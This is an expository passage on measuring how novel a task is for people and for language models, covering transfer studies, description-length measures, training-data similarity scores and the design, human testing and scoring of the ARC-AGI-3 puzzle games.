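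Even a good list of rules can mislead if the learner solves the task another way. *Transfer*, a National Academies chapter on training, describes people who spent twelve sessions checking sums such as A + 2 = D. At first they counted through the alphabet, taking about 486 milliseconds longer for each extra step. By the last session, the extra time per step had fallen to 45 milliseconds, but it rose almost to its original level when the researchers changed the letters. A rule count would have predicted nearly complete transfer because the counting rules were the same, but people had apparently memorised the answers.

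The same uncertainty arises with language models. A researcher can write out the rules of the grid game but can't read directly from a model's weights which rules the model has already learned, or whether it would apply a rule or recall a solution.

### Nine dimensions of distance

Counting rules is practical for narrow skills like text editing, but nobody could list every rule a person learns in a statistics course. The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci offered a broader taxonomy in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002). They argue that the dispute over *far transfer* made little progress because researchers compared studies in which the transfer was far in different ways. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for the context.

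To score the grid game, we suppose that the frequent gamer finished a block-pushing game with switches at home last month and now plays the grid game as a paid test. The model has learned about such games from text and code, and its *harness* sends it the grid as digits.

| Dimension | Frequent gamer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill: a specific procedure or a general principle? | Both: how to push blocks, and that switches work at a distance | Possibly both, but only tests can show which |
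| Performance change: speed, accuracy or approach? | Fewer moves and better guesses | The same |
| Memory demands: must the learner recall and select the knowledge unaided? | Yes | Yes, unless the prompt contains a hint |
| Knowledge domain | Near: both are puzzle games | Near: the training text covers puzzle games |
| Physical context | Fairly near: home and a test site | No clear meaning |
| Temporal context | A month | No clear meaning |
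| Functional context: what is the activity for? | Moderate: play and paid work | Unclear: predicting text or earning reward, then playing |
| Social context: alone or with others? | Near: alone both times | No clear meaning |
| Modality | Near: a screen and keys both times | Far: prose and code, then a grid of digits |

Time is the clearest example of a dimension in Barnett and Ceci's scale that doesn't make sense for language models. A person may forget a game over a month or a year, so the delay between learning and testing is part of the transfer distance. A model's weights don't change between the end of training and the test, so the length of the delay makes no difference. The amount of text between a clue and the point where the model needs it might be a better equivalent, but that is a different dimension from Barnett and Ceci's.

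Transfer distance also has no obvious starting point for a language model. Barnett and Ceci classify experiments in which people learn one thing and then face another. The gamer's earlier game can serve as the first thing learned, but a model has learned from an enormous number of documents, and the nearest one may depend on the dimension. For example, a description of a block puzzle might be closest in domain, while a spreadsheet of digits is closest in modality.

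*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), a theoretical framework, would use the taxonomy to grade transfer by AI systems and measure how quickly performance falls as distance increases. This requires ordering the distances. The nine dimensions don't provide an order, because they don't determine whether a change of domain counts as a greater distance than a change of modality.

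### Training a copy and keeping the original

Researchers can build a scale of distance for models more easily if they choose the training tasks themselves. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 64 programming problems and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For each problem, they prepared tests that had less and less in common with it. In one, the model had to write the solution in C++ instead of Python. Another was a *disguised task*, the same underlying problem with a new story. A third needed the same type of algorithm, and the last was unrelated.

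They trained some copies on written solutions and others by reinforcement learning, and compared them at the point where each solved about 70% of the original problems. A further version had no additional training but saw a solved problem in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Version of the model | Original problem | In C++ | New story | Same type | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
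| Untrained copy | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Trained on solutions | 69 | 44 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 63 | 43 | 32 | 34 |
| Solved problem in the prompt | 65 | 57 | 63 | 17 | 10 |

Training on solutions didn't help once the story changed, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the score by 14 points. The distance from one problem to another therefore depends on both the problems themselves and how the learner studied the first. A solved problem in the prompt helped greatly when it matched the test problem under a new story, but when the match was looser or absent, the model did worse than with no example, an effect called *negative transfer*.

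The scale also doesn't perfectly match how far apart the problems are for the learner. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 12 points on unrelated problems and by only 8 on problems of the same type. With 64 problems at each level, the difference may be due to chance, but removing a shared feature evidently doesn't guarantee less transfer.

In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, Hongler and Emil (2025) measured transfer between whole games. In these games, the player writes a hint of up to ten tokens for a judge, which is another language model. In "Single Text", the hint should make a story easier for the judge to predict without using any of the story's words. In "Multi Texts", one hint should work for three stories. In "Dex Texts", the hint should make one story easier to predict and another harder.

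Hongler and Emil fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3 8B, one on each game, and tested each copy on all three games. They define the transfer value of game $G_1$ for game $G_2$ as

$$V_{G_1}(G_2) = \frac{\text{gain on } G_2 \text{ after training on } G_1}{\text{gain on } G_1 \text{ after training on } G_1}.$$

If training on the first game raises the score on that game by 8 points and the score on the second by 6, the value is 6/8, or 0.75. Transfer was clear, but learning "Single Text" helped more with "Dex Texts" than the other way round.

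Part of that inequality may come from the scoring, because "Dex Texts" counts the first story twice. Suppose each kind of training makes the judge one point less surprised by that story and has no effect on the other story. The score then rises by 1 in "Single Text" and by 2 in "Dex Texts". The transfer value is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, even though both copies have improved by the same amount. Singley and Anderson's percentage avoids this problem because it compares two gains on the same game. Here, it would be the gain on "Dex Texts" from training on "Single Text", divided by the gain from training on "Dex Texts" itself. The three games are also very similar, so the experiment can't show how well such training transfers to less similar games.

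### Why transfer depends on direction

A better reason to expect asymmetric transfer is that tasks can differ in size, so the rules they share make up a larger fraction of the smaller task. Suppose a simple game needs 20 rules, a complicated one needs 60, and they share 15. Someone who knows the complicated game already knows 75% of the rules for the simple one, but someone who knows the simple game knows only 25% of the rules for the complicated one.

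Two tasks can also use the same facts in opposite directions. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, discuss a study of people learning the programming language LISP. Some practised working out what a piece of code does, and others practised writing code to produce a given result. Each group became much better at the task it had practised than at the other. A later study found the same asymmetry but also some transfer to the unpractised task.

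In Taatgen's simulations, transfer from ED to the other editors fell as practice on ED increased, because the model moved from general steps to rules useful only in ED. If people learn the same way, an expert can be further from a new task, by this measure, than someone with moderate experience.

Transfer distance isn't a distance in the geometric sense. A geometric distance is the same in both directions and never negative, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If we define transfer distance as 100% minus transfer, the 105% transfer from ED to EDT gives a distance of −5%. A detour can also be shorter than the direct route. Suppose task A needs ten rules, task C needs ten different ones, and task B needs all twenty. The distance is 50% from A to B and 0% from B to C, but 100% from A directly to C. A map of games therefore can't show how novel each one is. A useful statement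 of distance has to name the starting task, the new task and the amount of practice.

### What researchers need to know about the learner's past

Counting rules or applying Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy requires a record of what the learner already knows. To calculate savings or transfer values, researchers need a comparable learner without the experience in question. They can create this comparison for a few hours of training by randomly assigning people to groups, but they can't find someone who matches a thirty-year-old gamer in everything except having played games.

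Models should be easier to study than people, since anyone who has the weights can train one copy and leave another unchanged. This gave Zhang and colleagues a nearly ideal control group. But the unchanged copy retains everything learned in the original training. To measure how much a model's performance depends on text about games, its developer would have to train a second model without that text. This would be expensive and would require finding all of it, including passages that describe switches and doors without mentioning games.

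Outsiders can do even less with the leading commercial models. Hongler and Emil point out that some closed models don't allow fine-tuning, so outsiders can only change the prompt, as in the lever experiment. The language model in the grid game took 60 moves. An outsider could measure how many of those moves a hint about switches would save, but not how many more the model would have needed if it had never read about switches.

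## Measuring novelty through description length and training data

Researchers who can't control or record a learner's history can still estimate from the task itself how much a solution would add to what the learner already knows. Information theory gives an exact definition of that amount.

### How many bits a solution adds

The *description length* of an object $x$, which Chollet writes as $H(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. A string of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a short description, because a short program can print "01" 500 times. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its description length is about 1,000 bits.

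The *conditional* description length $H(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input. Suppose $x$ is a record of coin tosses and $y$ is the same record with every 0 and 1 swapped. The two records differ at every position, but $H(x \mid y)$ is only a few bits because the program just has to swap the digits back. To measure novelty, let $x$ be a solution to the task and $y$ everything the learner knows. The task is more novel when $H(x \mid y)$ is larger.

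Two learners who can both plan a route play the first level of the grid game. All the sizes here are invented. The solution consists of four statements: the keys move the white cell, the grey cell is a pushable block, pushing the grey cell lowers the dark barrier, and the green cell is the goal. These statements mention a colour five times. With 16 possible colours, each mention takes 4 bits, for a total of 20 bits. The statements also use four concepts: the player's figure, the pushable block, the switch and the goal. A learner who knows 64 concepts needs 6 bits to pick out each one, so the four concepts take 24 bits and the whole solution takes 44 bits.

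A learner who lacks the concept "pushable block" has to spell out that the block moves one cell in the same direction when the figure moves into it, unless something is behind the block, in which case neither moves. If this definition takes 60 bits, the solution takes $20 + 18 + 60 = 98$ bits, so the level is 54 bits more novel to this learner than to one who has all four concepts. A learner with none of the four concepts would need $20 + 4 \times 60 = 260$ bits.

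In the Bayesian terms used earlier, a learner who favours short descriptions gives a set of rules that takes $L$ bits a credence of roughly $2^{-L}$. The 54 bits therefore make the correct rules $2^{54}$ (about 18 quadrillion) times less probable at the start for the learner without the concept than for the learner with it. Evidence from playing makes up the difference. If every key press supplied two bits of information about the rules, the learner without the concept would need 27 more presses. But one well-chosen push could supply much more than two bits, so the number of bits doesn't determine the number of moves. The learner also has to encode the definition only once, so on the second level a block takes 6 bits again.

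Conditional description length leaves out the effort of finding the right knowledge. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students, for instance, needed a hint to use a story they remembered. Pointing to one memory in a million takes only 20 bits, but a person searching by trial and error may have to check all of them.

The length of the shortest program also can't represent *negative transfer*, in which prior knowledge makes a new task harder. Extra knowledge never adds more than a few bits to the shortest program, because the program can ignore it, but people often fail to ignore what they know. One way to represent negative transfer is to measure length in a code that reflects the learner's expectations, where giving some rules shorter codes means giving others longer ones. The code for a player who expects blocks to belong on marked plates might use 2 bits for "plate" and 10 for "switch", and the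 grid game would then take 48 bits to describe instead of 44.

### Chollet's formal account

Chollet built a definition of intelligence out of these quantities. A system first learns from a curriculum $C$, the series of situations and feedback it receives in training, and then has to reach a certain level of skill in an evaluation. Let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches this level and $S_C$ the shortest program that performs optimally on the curriculum. The *generalization difficulty* of the task is

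$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_C)}{H(S)}.$$

Chollet's text describes this ratio as the fraction of the solution that the training solution explains, but the formula gives the fraction it doesn't explain. A higher value means a harder task only under the formula's definition.

The curriculum can greatly change the generalization difficulty. If it contains only one level of the grid game, the shortest program that wins it is a list of twelve key presses. At 2 bits each, the list takes 24 bits, far fewer than the 260 bits of the full rules. The list is useless on a level with another layout, so the generalization difficulty is close to 1. Each further training level adds about 24 bits to the list. With eleven levels, the list takes 264 bits, so the rules become the shortest training program, and the difficulty falls to about 0 for test levels that follow the same rules.

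The same ratio can compare two tasks if the solution to an earlier task replaces $S_C$. It then resembles Singley and Anderson's share of missing rules, but measured in bits instead of rules. Chollet also has a version for a particular learner, in which the program can read the learner's starting state $L_0$ as well as $S_C$. This version excludes whatever the developer has already built in.

Chollet calls what the learner has at the start its *priors* and measures them as the share of the solution they supply:

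$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}.$$

In the grid game, $P$ is $(260-44)/260$, or 83%, for the learner with all four concepts and $(260-98)/260$, or 62%, for the one who lacks "pushable block".

*Experience* is the relevant information that the learner receives during the curriculum. If $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$ and $d_t$ the data it receives then, experience is

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \big[ H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, d_t) \big].$$

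The sum excludes data that is irrelevant to the solution and information that the learner has already absorbed. Information that the learner received but didn't absorb counts again each time it arrives.

Intelligence, for Chollet, is *skill-acquisition efficiency*, the skill a learner reaches on difficult tasks relative to the priors and experience it needed:

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}} \left[ w_T\, \theta_T \sum_C p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right].$$

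Here $\theta_T$ is the required level of skill on task $T$, $w_T$ is the value the evaluator puts on it, and $p_C$ is the probability of each curriculum that leads to this skill. The formula uses the version of difficulty defined for a particular learner.

Suppose that every training level contains all 98 bits that the learner without "pushable block" is missing. If the learner absorbs them on the first level, $E$ is $98/260$, or 0.38, and the denominator, $P + E$, is exactly 1. If it absorbs nothing until the fifth level, the same 98 bits count five times, so $E$ rises to 1.88 and $P + E$ to 2.51. Its efficiency is then 40% as high, all else being equal.

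The result also depends on when the measurement starts. If $L_0$ is a finished language model, whatever it learned about blocks from its training text counts once, as part of $P$. If $L_0$ is the untrained network, every relevant passage that the network failed to absorb counts towards $E$, and the denominator may be many times larger. For people, $L_0$ could similarly be a newborn or an adult on the day of the test. A fair comparison would need equivalent starting points, and it is far from obvious which are equivalent.

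*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the whole intuitive idea of intelligence is just skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. This doubt doesn't affect the use of generalization difficulty to measure novelty, because that use requires no view about what intelligence is.

### Why nobody can calculate these quantities exactly

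Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. A working program therefore gives only an upper limit on description length. This matters more for Chollet's ratios than for single lengths, because overestimating a length can push a ratio either way. Suppose researchers find a 300-bit solution to the grid game and miss the 260-bit one. If they get the 98 bits right, they will put the learner's priors at 67% when the true figure is 62%. If they also overestimate the 98 bits as 150, they will get 50%.

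Description length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for pushable blocks, the 54-bit difference between the learners disappears. A description's lengths in two general-purpose languages can't differ by more than the length of a program that translates between them. That difference may be negligible for a description of a million bits, but the rules of a small game could easily be shorter than the translator.

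The largest obstacle is again that we have no full record of what the learner knows. A program could at least read a model's weights, but nobody knows how to find the shortest program that extracts a solution from them. Chollet himself considers it impractical to quantify priors fully.

Researchers can approximate description length by searching a restricted family of programs. CompressARC, a small network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, fits itself to one puzzle at a time. According to Chollet and colleagues, it adjusts these numbers gradually instead of searching through possible programs, and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. It solved only 4% of ARC-AGI-2, so for most of those puzzles it didn't find a description that captures the rule.

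*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* gives another approximation by estimating how much *inductive bias* a task requires, meaning the assumptions that let a learner go beyond its training data. It finds that random noise in the inputs can greatly increase this amount. Random flecks on the grid game's screen might therefore make it much harder to generalize without adding any new rules, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the game contains anything conceptually new.

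### Comparing two games with one program

The ARC Prize Foundation used a practical test related to conditional description length to check that each new game in ARC-AGI-3 differed enough from the others. If one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions joined together, the foundation considered the games probably too alike.

Suppose a program for the grid game has 200 lines, and a program for a second game, in which pushing a block extends a bridge, has 180. Together they have 380 lines, so the games fail the test if one program of 190 lines or fewer solves both. If the two programs share 170 lines, for finding routes and pushing blocks, a combined program needs those 170 lines, 30 more for the grid game and 10 more for the bridge game, for a total of 210. That is 45% shorter than 380, so the games pass as distinct, even though somebody who has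 solved the first needs only 10 new lines for the second.

This leniency applies to any two programs, because sharing code can save at most the length of the shorter one, which is never more than half of the total. Savings from shared lines alone reach 50% only if the two programs are identical. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to either.

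Games can also fail the test because their separate programs are longer than they need to be. If each program lists the moves for every level and takes 300 lines, a single 250-line program that works out the moves for both games is 58% shorter than the two combined. The comparison also means little without a limit on moves or running time, because a program that tries every possible sequence of keys might solve almost any pair of games in a few dozen lines. With concise programs and such a limit, failing the test is strong evidence that two games are alike, but passing is weak evidence that they differ.

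The test also measures how far apart two games are, not how far a game is from what a player has already played. The 45% figure is the same for the adult who plays video games, the adult who doesn't, and the program that starts from random settings. It would be the same for somebody who had already played both games. The Foundation requires its games to be new relative to existing video games, and developers could in principle write solutions to some of those existing games and run the same comparison. That would measure how far a game is from those on the market, which still differ from the games any one player has played.

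To adapt the test to a learner, researchers would need a library of programs for everything the learner can already do. They would then count the lines of code that the new game adds. This count is a conditional description length, so researchers would again face the problem of writing down what the learner knows.

### Searching the training data

Most of a language model's past is recorded in its training text. Researchers with access to that text can search it for the passage most similar to a given text, as in Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty.

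The simplest method is to count the word sequences that don't occur in the training text. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "the white cell pushes the grey block and the barrier drops", and the new text is the same except that the block is red. The new sentence has nine sequences of three words. Three of them contain "red" and don't occur in the training sentence, so it is 33% new. With sequences of five words, five out of seven are new, or 71%. The result depends heavily on the sequence length the researcher chooses. A paraphrase such as "a pale square shoves a dark crate, so a gate opens" has no word in common with the original and counts as 100% new at any length.

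Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, try to solve the problem of paraphrase with *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. They define the novelty of a text $y$ relative to a training corpus $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\big),$$

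where $\phi$ produces the embedding and the cosine is 1 for lists that point the same way. If the closest passage has a cosine of 0.8, the text's novelty is 0.2.

They applied this to the 360-million and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training text is public. For each text a model wrote, they retrieved the 100 closest passages of training text. They then cut the text and those passages into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and compared the pieces with a finer, token-by-token method. They divided each score by the typical score of human writing that wasn't in the training text. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training data as new human writing is, and a higher result means it is closer, and so less novel.

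When the models continued passages from 1,210 human documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Both wrote less novel text when they had no passage to continue. Davydov and colleagues found that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than studies of word sequences had suggested, as one would expect if those studies had missed paraphrases. Novelty also varied with the type of task, and training the models to follow instructions increased it.

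A score of 1 doesn't show that a text contains a new idea, since people also repeat what others have written. Nonsense looks highly novel because nobody has written it before, so Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers when they compared mathematics and question answering.

All of these scores apply to what a model writes. Scoring a task this way would require embedding its description, and the result would depend on whether the researcher described the task with a paragraph of rules or a grid of digits. Descriptions with similar embeddings can also differ in ways that matter for the solution. For example, "pushing the block lowers the barrier" and "pushing the block raises the barrier" would probably get similar embeddings, but a player who expects one rule and meets the other will make mistakes.

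In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three trained people rate 300 attempts by AI agents at machine-learning competitions by how much each attempt differed from the agent's earlier ones. The ratings correlated more strongly with the embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt (0.64) than with the average distance to all earlier attempts (0.50), which supports defining novelty by the closest item in the record. GPT-5's judgements, made on the raters' five-point scale, correlated more strongly than either distance (0.73).

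Bhushan and colleagues distinguish novelty relative to the agent's own attempts from novelty relative to what people have tried, which they judge using 877 to 3,747 public solutions per competition. The first measure covers only a single run of at most ten attempts. An approach that is new within that run may appear many times in the model's training text, so the measure leaves out most of the agent's experience.

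### Rating how unusual a task is

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they can ask someone to estimate how common a task is. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a rating, called *atypicality*, among its 18 scales for describing test questions. It is meant to detect questions that a model may answer from memory because they were in its training data (*contamination*).

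The scale runs from 0 to 5+ and takes into account both the type of task and the particular question. "What is 2 + 2?" is at level 0 because the exact question and its answer are very common. Adding a 16-digit number to a 17-digit one is at level 3 because the particular sum is rare, even though addition is common. A puzzle about five characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, is at level 4. Level 5+ is for tasks with no close relatives, such as designing 20 Formula 1 circuits in the shapes of constellations. Zhou and colleagues state that any task found in standard tests or benchmarks should be below level 5. A game that was entirely new when its designers released it would therefore have to drop below level 5 once its benchmark became standard.

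Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated samples and discussed their larger disagreements. They report agreement on atypicality of 0.80 among the five and 0.83 between their consensus and GPT-4o, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The raters therefore have similar opinions about which questions are unusual, but nobody compared those opinions with training text to see whether they are right. Researchers could do so with SmolLM's public training data by checking whether questions rated more atypical lie further from the nearest passage in it.

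GPT-4o also seems to have applied the top of the scale loosely. Among the 4,443 questions on which no other demand exceeded atypicality, it put 60 at level 5, although every question came from a published benchmark. We can learn little from so few questions about how models perform on truly unusual tasks.

Atypicality is only moderately useful for predicting whether a model will answer correctly, ranking tenth in importance among 19 features of the questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score of 98.3% on questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, to contamination, which they infer from the questions' low atypicality. However, a set of harder mathematics questions has almost the same average atypicality (2.4, compared with 2.2 for the SAT), and GPT-4o got only 59% of those right. Familiarity may have helped on the SAT, but much of the difference must be because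 the SAT questions are easier.

The levels are meant to have a common meaning on all 18 scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3. This works for knowledge, where the levels run from primary school to postgraduate study, but not for atypicality, because far more than one adult in 100 can add two long numbers with pencil and paper. The atypicality rating describes how rare a question is in print, which may have little to do with how hard or unfamiliar people find it.

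### One scale for people and models

These measures would respond very differently to a *disguised task*, such as a written version of the grid game with a nonsense name for every object.

| Measure | What researchers need | What it misses | Likely effect of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional description length | The learner's knowledge and the shortest solution | The effort of finding relevant knowledge, and negative transfer | A few more bits |
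| 50% program test | Working solutions to both games | The player's past | Almost none |
| Word sequences | The training text | Paraphrases | The text looks almost entirely new |
| Nearest embedding | The training text and an embedding model | Small changes in wording that reverse a rule | The text looks somewhat newer |
| Atypicality rating | A rater and a description of the task | What a particular learner has met | Probably a higher level |

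None of these answers is correct for every learner. In Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks, random names barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro but left GPT-4.1 unable to solve any of the tasks. A measure that gives the renamed version the same degree of novelty for every learner must be wrong about at least one of these models.

Only conditional description length includes the learner in its definition, so in theory it could express a game's novelty to a person and to a model in the same unit. In practice, researchers can't specify what either already knows. The other measures that account for past experience use a record that doesn't match a person's experience. The atypicality scale compares tasks with the internet, textbooks and tests, which roughly match what a language model has read but cover only part of a person's life. The scale would therefore rate the family's unwritten card game as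 highly atypical even for the family, and the old text adventure with an online walkthrough as fairly typical even for people who have never heard of it.

Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for people wouldn't correct for this, because the game that is newer to people isn't always the one that is newer to models. The number version of tic-tac-toe, for example, is much harder than the ordinary board for people but not for language models, yet a single scale has to rank the two versions the same way for both. Researchers who want to compare people with models therefore need two estimates for each game, one based on a record of what the people have played and one based on the model's training data. They also need to check each estimate against how quickly that group learns.

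## ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed to be new to people and machines

Designers can try to make games that are new to both people and language models, instead of estimating how new an existing game is to each. The ARC Prize Foundation attempted this with ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. It consists of 135 puzzle games that an in-house studio made by hand. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing changes until the player acts. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal.

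### How the designers tried to make the games new

The Foundation allows the games to rely only on *core knowledge*, by which it means an understanding of objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and agents that pursue goals. Designers can't use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues' platform game would break these rules with its key and door, and the grid game might break them with its green goal. The Foundation also keeps the games' names secret, because a name could reveal what to do, and identifies each game by a code such as ls20.

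Game designers can remove familiar pictures more easily than familiar ideas. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes ls20 as a game about key combinations. Even if nothing in it looks like a key, someone who has matched keys to locks in other games probably has an advantage. Frequent players also know that a new level usually builds on the last one, which isn't core knowledge either.

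The games must also differ from existing video games and from one another, which the ARC Prize Foundation checked with the 50% program test. Each game has several rules and at least six levels. The first level is easy and introduces the controls, while later levels make the player combine what they have learned, so a game starts with new rules and moves on to new combinations of them. To limit the role of luck, random play may win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, though first levels can be easier. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

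Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The Foundation uses another 55, which are semi-private, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 fully private for a yearly competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and a developer could generate millions more in the same style. In ARC-AGI-3, the private games are deliberately harder than the public ones and share few of their rules, so generating variants of the public games should help much less. It could still help somewhat, because all the games have the same grid and controls and require the player to work out hidden rules.

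### New in structure but intuitive to people

The design closely follows the 2025 proposal for "novel games" by Ying and colleagues, who included Chollet and used an early version of ARC-AGI-3 as one of their examples. They ask for games that average people find intuitive and can learn, but whose structure differs so much from chess, Go or the Atari games that a program can't reuse knowledge of those games or look up a walkthrough.

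The requirements that a game have new structure and that it be intuitive work against each other. Ying and colleagues suggest that people find a game intuitive when it fits their inductive biases, which they say the cultural and physical environment has shaped. Making a game intuitive in this sense therefore brings it closer to people's past experience, while giving it new structure takes it further from every player's.

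Designers can partly satisfy both by building new rules from familiar concepts. Suppose a block doubles in size whenever the player walks around it. Probably nobody has played a game with this rule, but everyone understands blocks, growth and walking around things. Now suppose the barrier drops when the colour codes of the cells in one row add up to a multiple of seven. This rule is also new. A language model that receives the grid as digits might find it fairly soon, but people who see only colours would have almost no chance. ARC-AGI-3 excludes such a game because it depends on numbers, and Ying and colleagues would exclude it because it isn't intuitive.

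The games that remain are new, but of a kind people are good at. Ying and colleagues are open about this, since they want to measure how well machines adapt to the kinds of world that people live in. That aim is reasonable, but success on these games is evidence that a machine can adapt to novelty that suits people, not to novelty in general.

The proposal goes beyond ARC-AGI-3 in some respects. Ying and colleagues want some games to include other players, and others to offer instructions or demonstrations, so that researchers can test how well machines learn from these. Because novelty fades as players gain experience, they also want a process that keeps producing new games instead of a fixed set. They suggest altering popular games as one method, because people who know the original can learn the variant more easily. ARC-AGI-3 avoids resembling existing games, but it is a fixed set, and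 models released since March may have learned from its public part.

### The people who set the standard

The ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140 for attending plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on. Each attempt had a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. A game qualified only if at least two people finished every level. Otherwise it went back to its developer for changes.

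The two-person rule is lenient. If each player has a 10% chance of finishing a game and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 26%. A game that nine in ten people can't finish will therefore sometimes qualify, and this is more likely to happen when a studio tests many candidates, as the Foundation did with 414.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the Foundation's technical report gives 486. ARC Prize says participants varied in education, income, job sector and age. It doesn't mention their experience with video games, which one more question on a form could have recorded, so readers can't use the published description to compare people like the two adults in the grid game example.

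People also gained some relevant experience during the testing itself. The ARC Prize Foundation compares a model's first contact with the games to that of a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about them, but this fits only a participant's first game of the session. According to the Foundation, people played about nine games each, although its totals of 2,893 attempts by 486 people work out at six. When participants started a game, they had therefore already played, on average, between two and four others in the same format. Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of problems to form a learning set, but adults may well learn something about hidden-rule games from three or four.

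For the 25 public games, ARC Prize has published how many people played and how many finished. Adding up its table gives 342 plays, of which 145 reached the end, or 42%. The games vary widely:

| Game | Plays | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

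One game, lp85, had far more players than the others and a low success rate, but weighting every game equally raises the average success rate only to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

These figures are consistent with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games, because every game was finished by at least one person. Most attempts failed, however, and no participant finished all of the games. The private games are harder, so the share of successful attempts there may be lower than 42%.

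On the other hand, 42% may underestimate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so most of these players weren't running out of time. With $5 at stake per game, it made sense to abandon a hard one and try the next. However, the Foundation discarded sessions in which people did this with little effort, and it didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer, which raises the rate. Many of those who failed still completed most of the levels. Only two people finished all nine levels of bp35, but another four completed eight.

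### Scoring one level

ARC-AGI-3 measures *action efficiency*. The ARC Prize Foundation prints this formula for the score on one level:

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model takes and $h$ is the *human baseline*. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

Suppose ten people try a level of the grid game and seven finish it, in 15, 22, 27, 30, 40, 48 and 65 moves. The baseline is the median of these seven counts, 30. A model that takes 60 moves is half as efficient, so it scores $(30/60)^2$, or 25%. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a player who takes twice as many moves as a person should get less than half the points.

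The baseline was originally the second-best player's move count on each level. In this example that is 22 moves, and the model would have scored 13%. ARC Prize switched to the median because a lucky early choice could set a standard that good players couldn't reach, and it says the new baseline reflects more typical human play. But the median includes only the people who finished, and three of the ten here didn't. If we count those three as slower than everyone else, the median of all ten is 48 moves (taking the slower of the middle two, as ARC Prize does), and the model scores 64%.

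It is less clear whether the cap of 1.15 applies before or after squaring. If the model takes 20 moves, it is 1.5 times as efficient as the baseline. The printed formula reduces this to 1.15 and then squares it, so the level scores 132%. But elsewhere in the technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation says that levels score at most 115%, and ARC Prize also describes raising the maximum from 100% to 115%. That would mean applying the cap after squaring.

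The difference can affect a game's total. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6. Suppose a model reaches the cap on the first five levels but takes twice the baseline on the sixth, for a score of 25% there. With the printed formula, the weighted average is

$$\frac{15 \times 1.3225 + 6 \times 0.25}{21} = 101.6\%,$$

which the overall limit for a game reduces to 100%. With a cap of 115% the result is 89%, and with the original cap of 100% it is 79%. None of this mattered when models scored below 1%, but it matters for models that play faster than the baseline on most levels.

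It also means that a model can score 100% despite being less efficient than the median player on one level, because extra points from other levels can make up for it. This is true on either reading of the cap, although ARC Prize says that a model scoring 100% has matched or beaten the median player's efficiency on every level. In the six-level example with the 115% cap, the model could take 26% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%.

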